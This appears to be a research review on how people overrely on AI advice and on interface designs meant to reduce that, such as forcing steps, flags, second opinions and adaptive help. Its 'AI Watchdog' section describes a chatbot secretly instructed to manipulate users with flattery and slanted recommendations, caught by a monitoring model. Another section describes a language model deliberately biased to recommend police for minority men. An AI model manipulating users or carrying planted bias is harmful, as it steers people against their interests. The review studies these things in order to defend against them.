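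Cognitive forcing functions helped people with high and low need for cognition almost equally in identifying the main source, and the benefit was significant in both groups. On the full decision, the improvement was significant only for people with high need for cognition, and the case for unequal benefits rests on this result. Overreliance fell in both groups, but the fall was significant only among people with high need for cognition.

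A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ. Scores on the full decision rose by about nine percentage points in one group and three in the other, and the paper's standard errors suggest that chance could explain the gap. The scores were also close to zero, which makes the improvements hard to compare. Finding a good replacement takes some knowledge of food, so the less successful group may have noticed the AI's mistake as often but had more trouble choosing a replacement.

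Among people who saw an explanation immediately, those with high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thought, chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those with low need for cognition. The low group was no better at finding the right ingredient, but made other mistakes more often. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, the trait also did not reliably protect people from overreliance once they had consulted the chatbot.

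The ratings in this split give the most direct evidence that forcing can reduce acceptance. Compared with the immediate explanations, people with high need for cognition trusted the forcing designs significantly less and were less willing to use them. Ratings from people with low need for cognition hardly differed between the two. Buçinca and colleagues infer that this second group might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it, but the experiment didn't test a stricter version.

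### Thinking harder, or seeing less advice?

Neither performance nor ratings differed significantly among the experiment's three forcing designs: a button, a first answer and a delay. Each participant saw at most two designs, so the comparisons between individual designs rest on small groups. The results do not establish that the three designs work equally well, or that each of them works.

The three designs may also work in different ways. Someone who never clicks the button to see the AI's advice can't overrely on it. Someone who has already chosen an answer may keep it out of attachment. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds has time to look at the photograph properly. Only the last of these clearly involves more analysis, and none requires anyone to read the explanation. The researchers measured people's choices and ratings, which can't separate these possibilities. The difference would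 matter to a bank, because an on-demand design that works because officers don't see the advice will also deprive them of good advice.

The AI's mistakes in the experiment also suited cognitive forcing. They were all of one type, the evidence against them was in the photograph, and about half of the people working alone got those questions right. A pause can help someone notice missing rice, but it helps less if they have looked carefully and still can't tell whether the advice is right.

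Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single low-stakes task, and that they used lay participants because experts are hard to recruit. They expect the findings to generalise because experts also rely on heuristics when they make critical decisions. This suggests that experts face the same problem, but it doesn't establish that the same remedy will work for them. The SLOW checklist gave doctors a compulsory step at every case, and it didn't improve their performance.

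## Have cognitive forcing functions held up in later experiments?

Later experiments support cognitive forcing functions less clearly than the 2021 meal experiment did. Researchers have had people practise without the AI, shown them only part of an explanation, asked them questions about the AI's plan, and made them reply to warnings. These forcing steps are new, so the experiments test the general idea rather than repeat Buçinca and colleagues' button, first answer or 30-second delay.

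### Practising without the AI first

People who have just done a task alone might be harder to mislead because they know how to do it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with pictures of made-up tissue samples. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and participants judged which colour was more common to decide whether the patient had a fictitious disease.

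In their third experiment, 197 people recruited through Prolific classified 40 samples alone and 40 with a simulated AI, whose verdict appeared above each sample. About half started alone and the rest with the AI. The AI was right on 30 of its 40 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 40:60 mix of dark and light cells.

| Errors on the 40:60 samples | First half | Second half |
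|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

People who had just classified 93% of these samples correctly on their own made as many errors with the AI as people who had it from the start, although Vicente and Matute had predicted that starting alone would protect them. Around 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Error rates varied so much from person to person that the 37% probably combines people who nearly always followed the wrong verdict with people who hardly ever did.

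This design was more like having loan officers assess 40 applications alone in the morning and another 40 with the model in the afternoon, so it did not test deciding first. Having people answer every sample themselves before seeing the model's answer might still have helped.

People who started with the AI kept making its mistake on a third of these samples after they stopped getting its advice, which raises a different problem for decide-first designs. In the second experiment (199 people), the error rate on these samples fell from 35% to 18% once people lost the AI, but it was only 5% among people who had never had it. A loan officer who has worked with a model for months may therefore have learned some of its errors. If she has to decide first, she may make the same mistake herself, and the model's recommendation will then seem to confirm her answer.

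Telling people that the AI makes mistakes may work better than practice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three more experiments in a medical setting and conclude that such warnings make people less likely to take on the AI's bias.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

A partial explanation leaves a gap that the person has to fill by thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations in two studies with Prolific participants. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links were labelled with their lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

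People who saw partial explanations relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, and people who saw full explanations relied on them even less. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better.

Comparing partial explanations with full ones shows the effect of leaving something out, which in these studies made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Comparing partial explanations with no explanation is less informative because a partial explanation also gives people some information about the solution, so the comparison can't show that the omission made them think.

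People can check the answers in both tasks. They can add up the lengths along a suggested path, much as they can see whether a route through a maze crosses a wall. When a full explanation makes checking easy, removing part of it makes checking harder. Partial explanations might do better where full ones mislead people, as fluent paragraphs about unfamiliar subjects can, but that would need a separate test. De Jong and colleagues suggest using partial explanations where overreliance is especially dangerous, such as in medical diagnosis, but their results give designers little reason to prefer partial explanations when a full one of the same kind is available.

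### Asking questions about the AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan, a list of the steps the system proposes to take, before or alongside the finished work. The plan should help people notice when the system has misunderstood them, but they may accept it as readily as any other output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help. They recruited 214 people in the UK and the US through Prolific in July and August 2025.

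Each participant reviewed the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had written all the plans and drafts in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant extra steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. There were four versions of the forcing step:

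- **Assumptions (45 people).** Participants picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. They could select an answer from a list or write their own.
- **What-if (50 people).** Participants picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people).** Participants answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
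- **None (60 people).** Participants clicked a "Proceed" button.

The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone's feedback accepted work that contained a planted error. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and only these two groups differed significantly. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. But overreliance did not differ significantly between that question and clicking "Proceed", and the gap between the two questions may also have arisen because the what-if question increased overreliance.

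In the unadjusted results, people who answered the assumptions question gave the most accurate feedback. In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback appear to be less than half those of people who had no question. The adjustment reverses the order of all four groups and the comparison between tasks with and without errors, yet the paper describes the two rankings as consistent. The adjusted analysis may have predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback by mistake. If so, it would favour the assumptions question over no question, but only a correction from Ghosh and colleagues could settle this.

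Other features of the experiment make it hard to isolate the effect of forcing. GPT-4o wrote the possible assumptions for each step, so the group that saw them got new information about the plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant didn't know how to start checking a draft until the assumptions question prompted them to return to the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source document. The group with no question still had to rate the work twice and write feedback, and could earn a bonus for doing it well. That may have prompted much of the checking that the forcing questions were meant to prompt.

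Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone. But the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group, and participants found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions question.

### Replying to a warning

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that manipulates its users. They recruited 150 people in the US through Prolific and asked them to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation on social media. GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's messages. At ten fixed points, it received hidden instructions to steer the user with a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people against their interests. For example, it might flatter the user before making a suggestion, or describe one hotel much more warmly than another.

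A separate language model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and displayed a warning that named the suspected tactic and prompted the user to think about the exchange. Some participants could dismiss the warning, while others had to type a reply of any length before they could continue. Two more groups got no warnings during the conversation but read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these groups also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

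After each attempt, the participant made a choice, and the researchers measured how often people did what the chatbot was steering them towards.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

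Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance compared with no help, although the researchers had predicted that the warning requiring a written reply would work best. The difference between the two warnings was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

Each group had only 30 people, so these averages are imprecise. Rough 95% ranges for the benefit, calculated from the published standard deviations, are 8 to 28 percentage points for the dismissible warning and zero to about 18 points for the warning with a reply. A larger experiment could find that the two work equally well, or that the reply cancels most of the benefit.

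The choice of hotel gives the clearest evidence of better decisions. The chatbot favoured a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than the alternative, and participants could check both hotels through links to Google. Half of the people without help chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning (15 people versus four in a group of 30).

On other choices, resisting the chatbot wasn't necessarily wise, because a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be good. The analysis covers only choices that followed an attempt at manipulation, so it can't show whether the warnings also discouraged people from taking good advice given without manipulation. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as resistance, and 54 of the 300 choices at the ends of the two tasks went unanswered.

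People could click a flag beside any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. The dismissible warning did not significantly increase flagging, and people who had seen it later reported no more awareness of manipulation than the others. Measuring only whether people recognised manipulation would have missed its effect on their choices.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

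In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla and colleagues studied cognitive forcing when the AI's advice was biased. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 participants made decisions about the risk of psychiatric violence, and three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

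*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier example of such bias. In its experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts were asked whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without AI, but when a biased AI made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

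This kind of bias appears only when someone compares many cases. A recommendation to send the police may look reasonable in any single emergency, whereas the missing rice in the meal experiment was visible in the photograph. If Vejandla and colleagues' participants faced a similar bias, thinking harder about each emergency may not have revealed it.

The result for need for cognition resembles Buçinca and colleagues' claim that forcing helped people high in the trait more, although their evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people it was meant to help, who are the least inclined to think about the advice.

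### Why the results differ

The results depend partly on what each experiment compared forcing with. In the meal experiment, the alternative was an immediate explanation, which had made people much worse at spotting the AI's mistakes than they were alone, so forcing had plenty of room to help. In *AI Watchdog*, the alternative was a warning that already worked, so a written reply had less room to help. De Jong and colleagues' partial explanations look good against one of the study's two comparison groups and bad against the other.

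Designers can learn most from comparing the same interface with and without the forcing step. Ghosh and colleagues did this for their questions and Poonsiriwong and colleagues for the written reply, and neither team found a significant benefit. Nobody in the meal experiment had to answer a question about the AI's advice, so its results don't directly support the kind of prompt these later experiments tested. Both teams still cite it as evidence that making people reflect reduces overreliance, and Ghosh and colleagues even describe it as requiring people to consider why the AI might be wrong.

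A lack of knowledge, which extra thinking time can't fix, explains little of the disappointing evidence here. Vicente and Matute's participants had just classified the misleading samples correctly, and Adam and colleagues' participants made unbiased decisions without AI. These people knew enough and still followed the AI. To help them, a forcing step would have to make them apply what they knew to the case in front of them, which a few minutes of practice beforehand evidently didn't do.

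The forcing steps in the meal experiment came before people saw the advice, while the plan questions and written replies came after. Someone who already likes a suggestion may answer a question about it by defending it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise this possibility because the group that had to write replies followed the steering towards favoured brands more often than any other group, though they did not test that difference statistically and it may be chance. One person in Ghosh and colleagues' interviews said the what-if question helped them see the importance of each step in the plan, which also fits this explanation because it sounds more like appreciating the plan than checking it. An experiment could test the explanation by asking some people the question before the advice and others the same question after it.

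Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. Asking psychologists to answer before they see the AI's advice may therefore lead those who answer wrongly to dismiss correct advice.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest that a brief warning can change a person's choice with little effort, while writing a reply uses attention the person needs to examine the chatbot's message. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't measure attention or mental effort.

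People may stop taking a forcing step seriously once they have seen it many times. In *AI Watchdog*, the chatbot sent each participant 28 messages. The published error rates imply that the detector raised about 13 alerts per person, and that roughly four were false alarms, on messages in which the chatbot had not been instructed to be manipulative. People in the written-reply group would therefore have had to stop and type about 13 times in a session of 30 to 40 minutes.

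Research on computer security gives mixed guidance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people get used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings change in appearance, and disregard warnings more when they interrupt another task. But their literature review also includes an experiment in which temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. In medicine, *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions alert fatigue among physicians and work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

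Habituation is less convincing as an explanation of Ghosh and colleagues' results. Their participants had to consider the assumptions behind only one step of each plan, but on average they chose to look at more than one. Still, each participant spent about an hour with the system, while a loan officer would use hers every day. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, one commentator, Riva, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate some friction. But he thinks people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

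**Use of right advice.** In the meal experiment, forcing seemed to make people use right advice slightly less, which may have cancelled out its benefit. The later experiments do little to settle whether forcing generally has this effect on right advice. Ghosh and colleagues measured how often people wrongly rejected error-free work and found the highest rate in the group with no question. The differences were not significant, so the results give no sign that forcing increases wrong rejections, but they don't rule it out. In Vicente and Matute's other samples, the task was so easy that people got nearly everything right with or without the AI, so those samples can't show whether forcing reduces the use of right advice.

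These are the main comparisons:

| Experiment | Task and participants | Forcing step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | Classifying tissue samples (197 people) | 40 samples alone before using the AI | 37% errors on misleading samples with the AI, the same as for people who started with it |
| De Jong and colleagues | Finding shortest paths (264) and correcting text (210) | Partial explanation | Less overreliance than with no explanation, more than with a full one |
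| Ghosh and colleagues | Reviewing an AI's plans and drafts (214) | Questions about assumptions, what-ifs or both | No significant difference in overreliance from clicking "Proceed" |
| Vejandla and colleagues, as summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Decisions about mental health emergencies (373) | Three forcing steps | No reduction in the bias from the AI's advice |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Planning a trip and a presentation with a manipulative chatbot (150, in groups of 30) | Written reply to each warning | 63.0% followed the steering, not significantly different from 71.7% with no help or 53.7% with a dismissible warning |

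## What can an interface offer instead of a recommendation and its explanation?

Designers can change what the system gives the person instead of adding a step to the decision. The loan officer could see a question, a flag, a second opinion, or evidence without a recommendation. The system could also adapt its help to the person and the case.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leaves the choice to her. If the loan officer is inclined to refuse the café owner, the system might list the debts and the missed payment as evidence for refusing, and the steady income as evidence against. She can't simply accept the system's recommendation, because it doesn't make one, and she sees the evidence against her own view.

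*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) mentions two relevant experiments. In one, people used an interactive version of evaluative AI to refine their hypotheses and see how the evidence fitted them. They seem to have liked this more than a fixed critique delivered after their decision. In the other, people checked facts with a language model, and relied less on its mistakes when they saw evidence on both sides of a claim.

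Seeing both sides could also make people doubt answers that are right. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted both right and wrong answers less often with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones, though both differences could be due to chance.

A simpler alternative is to keep the explanation and remove the recommendation. The loan officer would read that the café owner's debts take up much of her income, and would have to make the decision herself. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) found that people learned about a task from explanations given without a recommendation. People who also got a recommendation did not learn, although their explanations contained useful facts too. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people think more about an explanation when they still have to find the answer.

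However, they tested explanations alone only when the AI was right. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) included cases where it was wrong. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. The explanation was a fact about one of the exercises, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals". When the simulated AI favoured the worse set, the fact was true but irrelevant.

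In an experiment with 964 people, those with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations. They also made more mistakes on the questions that the AI got wrong. The experiment did not confirm either effect among people with a high need for cognition. The learning result is tentative because a comparison of all six kinds of support found no significant difference in learning.

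The extra mistakes are less surprising given that people had only two sets to choose from. A sentence praising pilates shows which set the AI prefers, so removing the recommendation hid very little. The result also complicates the idea that overreliance comes from not thinking. People may read an explanation carefully, learn a true fact from it and still make the wrong choice because of that fact.

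### Questions and flags

Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) turned explanations into questions. A system might ask, "If debts already take a third of the café owner's income, can she afford another instalment?" instead of stating that her debts are heavy. They reported that people judged logic better with such questions than with causal explanations.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had less success with questions in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. Their 108 participants answered each of the task's 20 questions alone, answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then got one of six kinds of further support. Before this further support, relative AI reliance was 0.42 and relative self-reliance was 0.54 on Schemmer and colleagues' measures, calculated from the published counts. The total is below 1, so people showed no sign of telling good suggestions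 from bad, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Questions written by the AI did not significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people received them, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. The questions also came after the suggestion. Ghosh and colleagues' questions about an AI's plan had the same timing, and they had no clear effect on overreliance either.

A flag describes something about the case without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* compared flags with recommendations in an experiment on mental health emergencies. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line and were told to send the police rather than medical help only if the man described might turn violent. Some participants read that the model recommended calling the police, while others read that it had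 flagged the call for risk of violence.

The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model. For some participants, the researchers used a version they had deliberately biased with only 2,000 short example sentences. This version recommended calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim.

The biased model's recommendations passed its bias on to both clinicians and lay people, but its flags did not. The odds ratios below show how strongly people followed each kind of advice. A ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the odds of calling the police.

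| | Clinicians | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, recommendation | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Biased model, flag | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Unbiased model, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Unbiased model, flag | 1.57 | 1.18 |

Flags therefore seem to have prevented bias largely because people gave them little attention. Lay people did not significantly follow the unbiased model's flags either. Clinicians did follow those flags, though less strongly than the model's recommendations, and they ignored the biased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

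The analysis covered how often people called the police but not whether they were right to, so it can't show how much good advice went unused because it was given as a flag. Even so, flags have an advantage over forcing functions against this kind of bias, because weaker advice limits the damage even when nobody notices the bias.

### Comparing the AI's answer with the likely alternative

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons why the AI's answer is better than a particular alternative, whereas an ordinary explanation gives the reasons for the answer itself. Miller's earlier review of how people explain things found that they usually want this kind of comparison. If the AI recommends medication A and a doctor has medication B in mind, she wants to know why B would be worse for this patient. A list of everything in favour of A may not include that.

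A system could ask the doctor for her answer first, but that would make it a decide-first design. Buçinca and colleagues instead predicted the answer people were likely to give. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

The system scored how well each exercise matched a person's fitness, goals and preferences, and multiplied each match by a weight for its importance. The researchers estimated one set of weights from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, and another from the choices of lay people. The expert's weights produced the AI's correct suggestions, and the lay weights predicted the most likely alternative. For each consideration, the system then calculated:

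*expert's weight × (match of the AI's suggestion − match of the likely alternative)*

A positive result favours the AI's suggestion, a negative result favours the alternative, and the explanation omits results of zero. GPT-4 turned the results into sentences. In Natalie's explanation, it wrote that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

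The analysis covered 628 people recruited through Prolific. They answered five questions alone, 14 with one of five kinds of support, and another five alone to measure what they had learned. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14. One group saw the AI's suggestion compared with a random exercise, and another answered first and then saw the suggestion compared with their own answer. The percentages adjust for how well people did at the start.

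| Support | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct with the support | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | about 30% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% | | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw the comparison with the predicted answer learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and did about as well while they had the AI. The gain was eight percentage points, less than half a question out of five, on a test taken straight after the practice. It is less certain that the prediction itself mattered, because the advantage over a random exercise was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

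The comparison with the no-support group is less reliable because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI help. This would make those groups look better at the task even if they had learned nothing.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, but the way the researchers simulated the AI's mistakes made it hard for them to do so. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that lay people were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared it with another wrong exercise, never the right one. Some people who "followed" the AI would therefore have chosen the same exercise unaided. The AI's wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy on these questions, from 29% among people without the AI to 14% among people with it.

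Answering first did not protect people from overreliance either. In the meal experiment, forcing designs had reduced overreliance, including one that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice. In this experiment, however, the AI's reply argued directly against the person's answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this made the advice more persuasive and may have cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

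### A second opinion

Adding an adviser is another way to make people consider an alternative. Research on advice between people has found that several independent opinions often lead to better decisions than one. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this with AI advice in three experiments on Mechanical Turk.

Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 15. In the first experiment (428 people), some also saw another worker's judgement. The researchers had picked that worker for agreeing with the model often (77% of the time), about half the time, or rarely (30%). All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly.

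The published regression coefficients show why. Converted into percentages, they give these chances that a typical participant followed the model on a typical review:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Disagreement from someone who often agrees with the model | 67% | 55% |
| Disagreement from someone who agrees half the time | 72% | 59% |
| Disagreement from someone who rarely agrees | 73% | 49% |

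A disagreement reduced reliance by 14 to 20 percentage points when the model was right and by somewhat more when it was wrong, but the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. Agreement did not make people trust the model more.

Some of these second opinions were also poor. The model made only five mistakes, so anyone who disagreed with it on 14 of the 20 reviews must have been wrong at least nine times. Participants had no direct way of knowing this. In the second experiment (516 people), they responded similarly whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or to another AI. Two of the four groups with second opinions in that experiment were significantly less accurate than people with the model alone.

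In the third experiment (336 people), participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Across everyone who had this option, overreliance still fell and underreliance still rose. The exception was people who asked at least once and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the model. They relied less on its mistakes than matched people without the option, and did not reject more of its right answers. But people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't in ways that matching doesn't remove.

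The participants also seem to have read very little. Each review had at least 280 words, yet the median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds. Reading every review in full in that time would have required a speed of nearly 2,000 words a minute. Participants could earn a bonus just by copying the model. People in such a hurry may have treated a disagreement as a signal to switch rather than a reason to reread. A loan officer with the file open might make better use of it.

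### Support that adapts to the person and the case

All of these designs give everyone the same help with every decision. An adaptive system could recommend an answer in one case, give only an explanation in another and offer no help in a third. In their study of exercise sets, Buçinca and colleagues treated the choice of help as a Markov decision process, which uses states, actions and rewards to model a series of decisions mathematically.

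The state describes the situation before each question:

- whether the person has a low or high need for cognition;
- which of four considerations decides the question (intensity, goal, safety or a medical condition);
- whether the AI is right;
- whether the person has got more than about 60% of earlier questions about that consideration right;
- whether the person did well on three questions at the start.

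These make 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. In each one the system can take four actions: give no help, show an explanation alone, show a recommendation with an explanation, or use an on-demand design. The reward is:

*r = (1 − λ)p + λd*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and *d* records whether they later answer a test question about the same consideration correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy on the current question, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

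A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly varied help, then used reinforcement learning to find the best policies from these records. This kind of learning is called offline because the system does not experiment on people while it learns. The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of the value of each action in each state, and updates it after each recorded decision:

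*Q ← Q + α(r + γ × best Q in the next state − Q)*

The learning rate α sets how far each record moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. For the accuracy policy γ was 0, so *Q* was roughly the share of correct answers that followed each action in each state. The data contained about 3,400 recorded decisions for 256 combinations of state and action, an average of about 13 each.

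The accuracy policy mostly showed a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, it also used the on-demand design when the AI was wrong. This worked much like giving no help, because they clicked to see the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need for cognition. The learning policy more often showed people with a low need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation, because they are less inclined to study an explanation once they have the answer.

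The researchers then tested the policies on new participants. In the first experiment (316 people), both groups were more accurate with the accuracy policy than when they always received a recommendation and explanation. In the second (964 people), the accuracy policy also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help.

Buçinca and colleagues report complementary performance for one group in each experiment. In the first, people with a high need for cognition scored 75%, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition scored 77%, compared with 73% for the AI alone. The published standard errors are about three percentage points, so these differences look less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest.

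A more serious problem is that the policy used information about whether the AI was right, which, as the researchers acknowledge, no real system has. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, a system with that information could avoid every mistake by recommending the other set whenever its first choice was wrong. The experiments show how much people might gain if a system could identify its own errors perfectly, which is an upper limit on the gain from a real system. A real system would have to use an estimate of its confidence, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice.

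The study also cites experiments by Gali Noti and Yiling Chen and by Shuai Ma and colleagues, who modelled the human decision-maker to work out when advice would help. Both teams reported complementary performance.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) offers a way to predict how people will respond to AI help. It models their decisions in a diabetes prediction task as a weighted sum of facts about the patient, with AI help changing the weights. Explanations seemed to redirect the attention of intuitive decision-makers more than that of reflective ones, which suggests that designers of adaptive systems should not assume an explanation will affect everyone equally. But the model treats each decision separately, so it can't represent someone who learns or gets tired.

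### Accuracy, learning, time and acceptance

No alternative does well on every measure, and the experiments used different tasks, so the results below don't rank the designs.

| Alternative | Accuracy and reliance | Learning | Time and acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against | Less reliance on a language model's mistakes in fact-checking | | People seem to prefer an interactive version to a fixed critique |
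| Explanation alone | More mistakes when the AI was wrong, for people with a low need for cognition | Better for the same people | No significant difference in enjoyment or trust |
| Questions | Better judgement of logic in one experiment, no significant gain in another | | |
| Flags | No bias from a biased model, but weak influence from an unbiased one | | |
| Contrastive explanation with a predicted answer | Same as an ordinary explanation | Better than an ordinary explanation | Greater sense of autonomy, similar mental demand |
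| Second opinion | Less overreliance, more underreliance | | Slower when the adviser often disagreed, but not when people had to ask |
| Adaptive help aimed at accuracy | Higher accuracy when the system knew if the AI was right | No consistent gain | No consistent difference in enjoyment |

Learning matters because people who lose a skill become worse at catching the AI's mistakes and may struggle without the AI. In one case that Buçinca and colleagues cite, a loss of accounting skill became apparent only when a company stopped using a fixed-asset management system it had used for many years.

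The help that produces the best immediate decision may not teach people the most. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy policy did well by keeping people away from the AI's advice. The learning policy withheld help less often, because even a wrong recommendation came with a true fact about exercise that people could learn. But learning was harder to improve than accuracy. In the first experiment on adaptive help, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, which gave participants fewer questions with help.

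Users don't reliably notice whether a system is teaching them anything. In the contrastive experiment, people who felt more competent had not learned more. In the larger experiment on adaptive help, people with a high need for cognition thought they had learned most from the accuracy policy and from one that rewarded accuracy and learning equally, but measured learning did not differ significantly between policies.

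These studies also weaken the claim that people dislike whatever makes them think. In the first adaptive experiment, people with a low need for cognition who learned more also tended to enjoy the task more. In the contrastive experiment, people shown two options felt as free to choose as people without AI, and freer than people given an ordinary explanation. People who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups with AI help. The timing and tone of the help may therefore affect acceptance more than the thinking it requires.

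Few of these experiments put people under time pressure, which could change the comparison. Buçinca and colleagues list time pressure among the conditions in which people rely on AI too much or too little, citing work by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) on the trade-off between accuracy and time. If reading the evidence for and against each option took the loan officer two extra minutes per application, 100 applications would take her more than three hours longer. She could use the evidence only for applications where the model is least certain, but she would then have less protection from its confident mistakes.

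## Do experts and users of AI agents over-rely too?

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and they judged one recommendation at a time. Doctors and data analysts know more about the decisions they make, so they might be harder to mislead. But many professionals now use AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and return finished work. An agent makes choices that its user didn't ask for and may never see, so its work is harder to check than a single recommendation.

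### Clinicians

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave psychiatrists in the United States written descriptions of patients and asked them to choose an antidepressant with help from a machine-learning model. According to Starke, D'Imperio and Ienca in *Out of their minds?* (2023), correct recommendations did not make the psychiatrists more accurate, and wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations made them less accurate.

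If correct advice didn't improve accuracy, a tool like this would lower it overall, even if the tool was rarely wrong. One study can't establish that correct advice has no benefit, because it could have missed a modest one, and psychiatrists reading a written case can't question the patient. Still, the harm from persuasive explanations is similar to what Kim and colleagues found among lay people using a chatbot.

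Other professionals have shown similar weaknesses. Both clinicians and lay people adopted a biased model's recommendations in the experiment on mental health emergencies. The psychologists in Bashkirova and Krpan's study accepted advice more often when it matched their own judgement.

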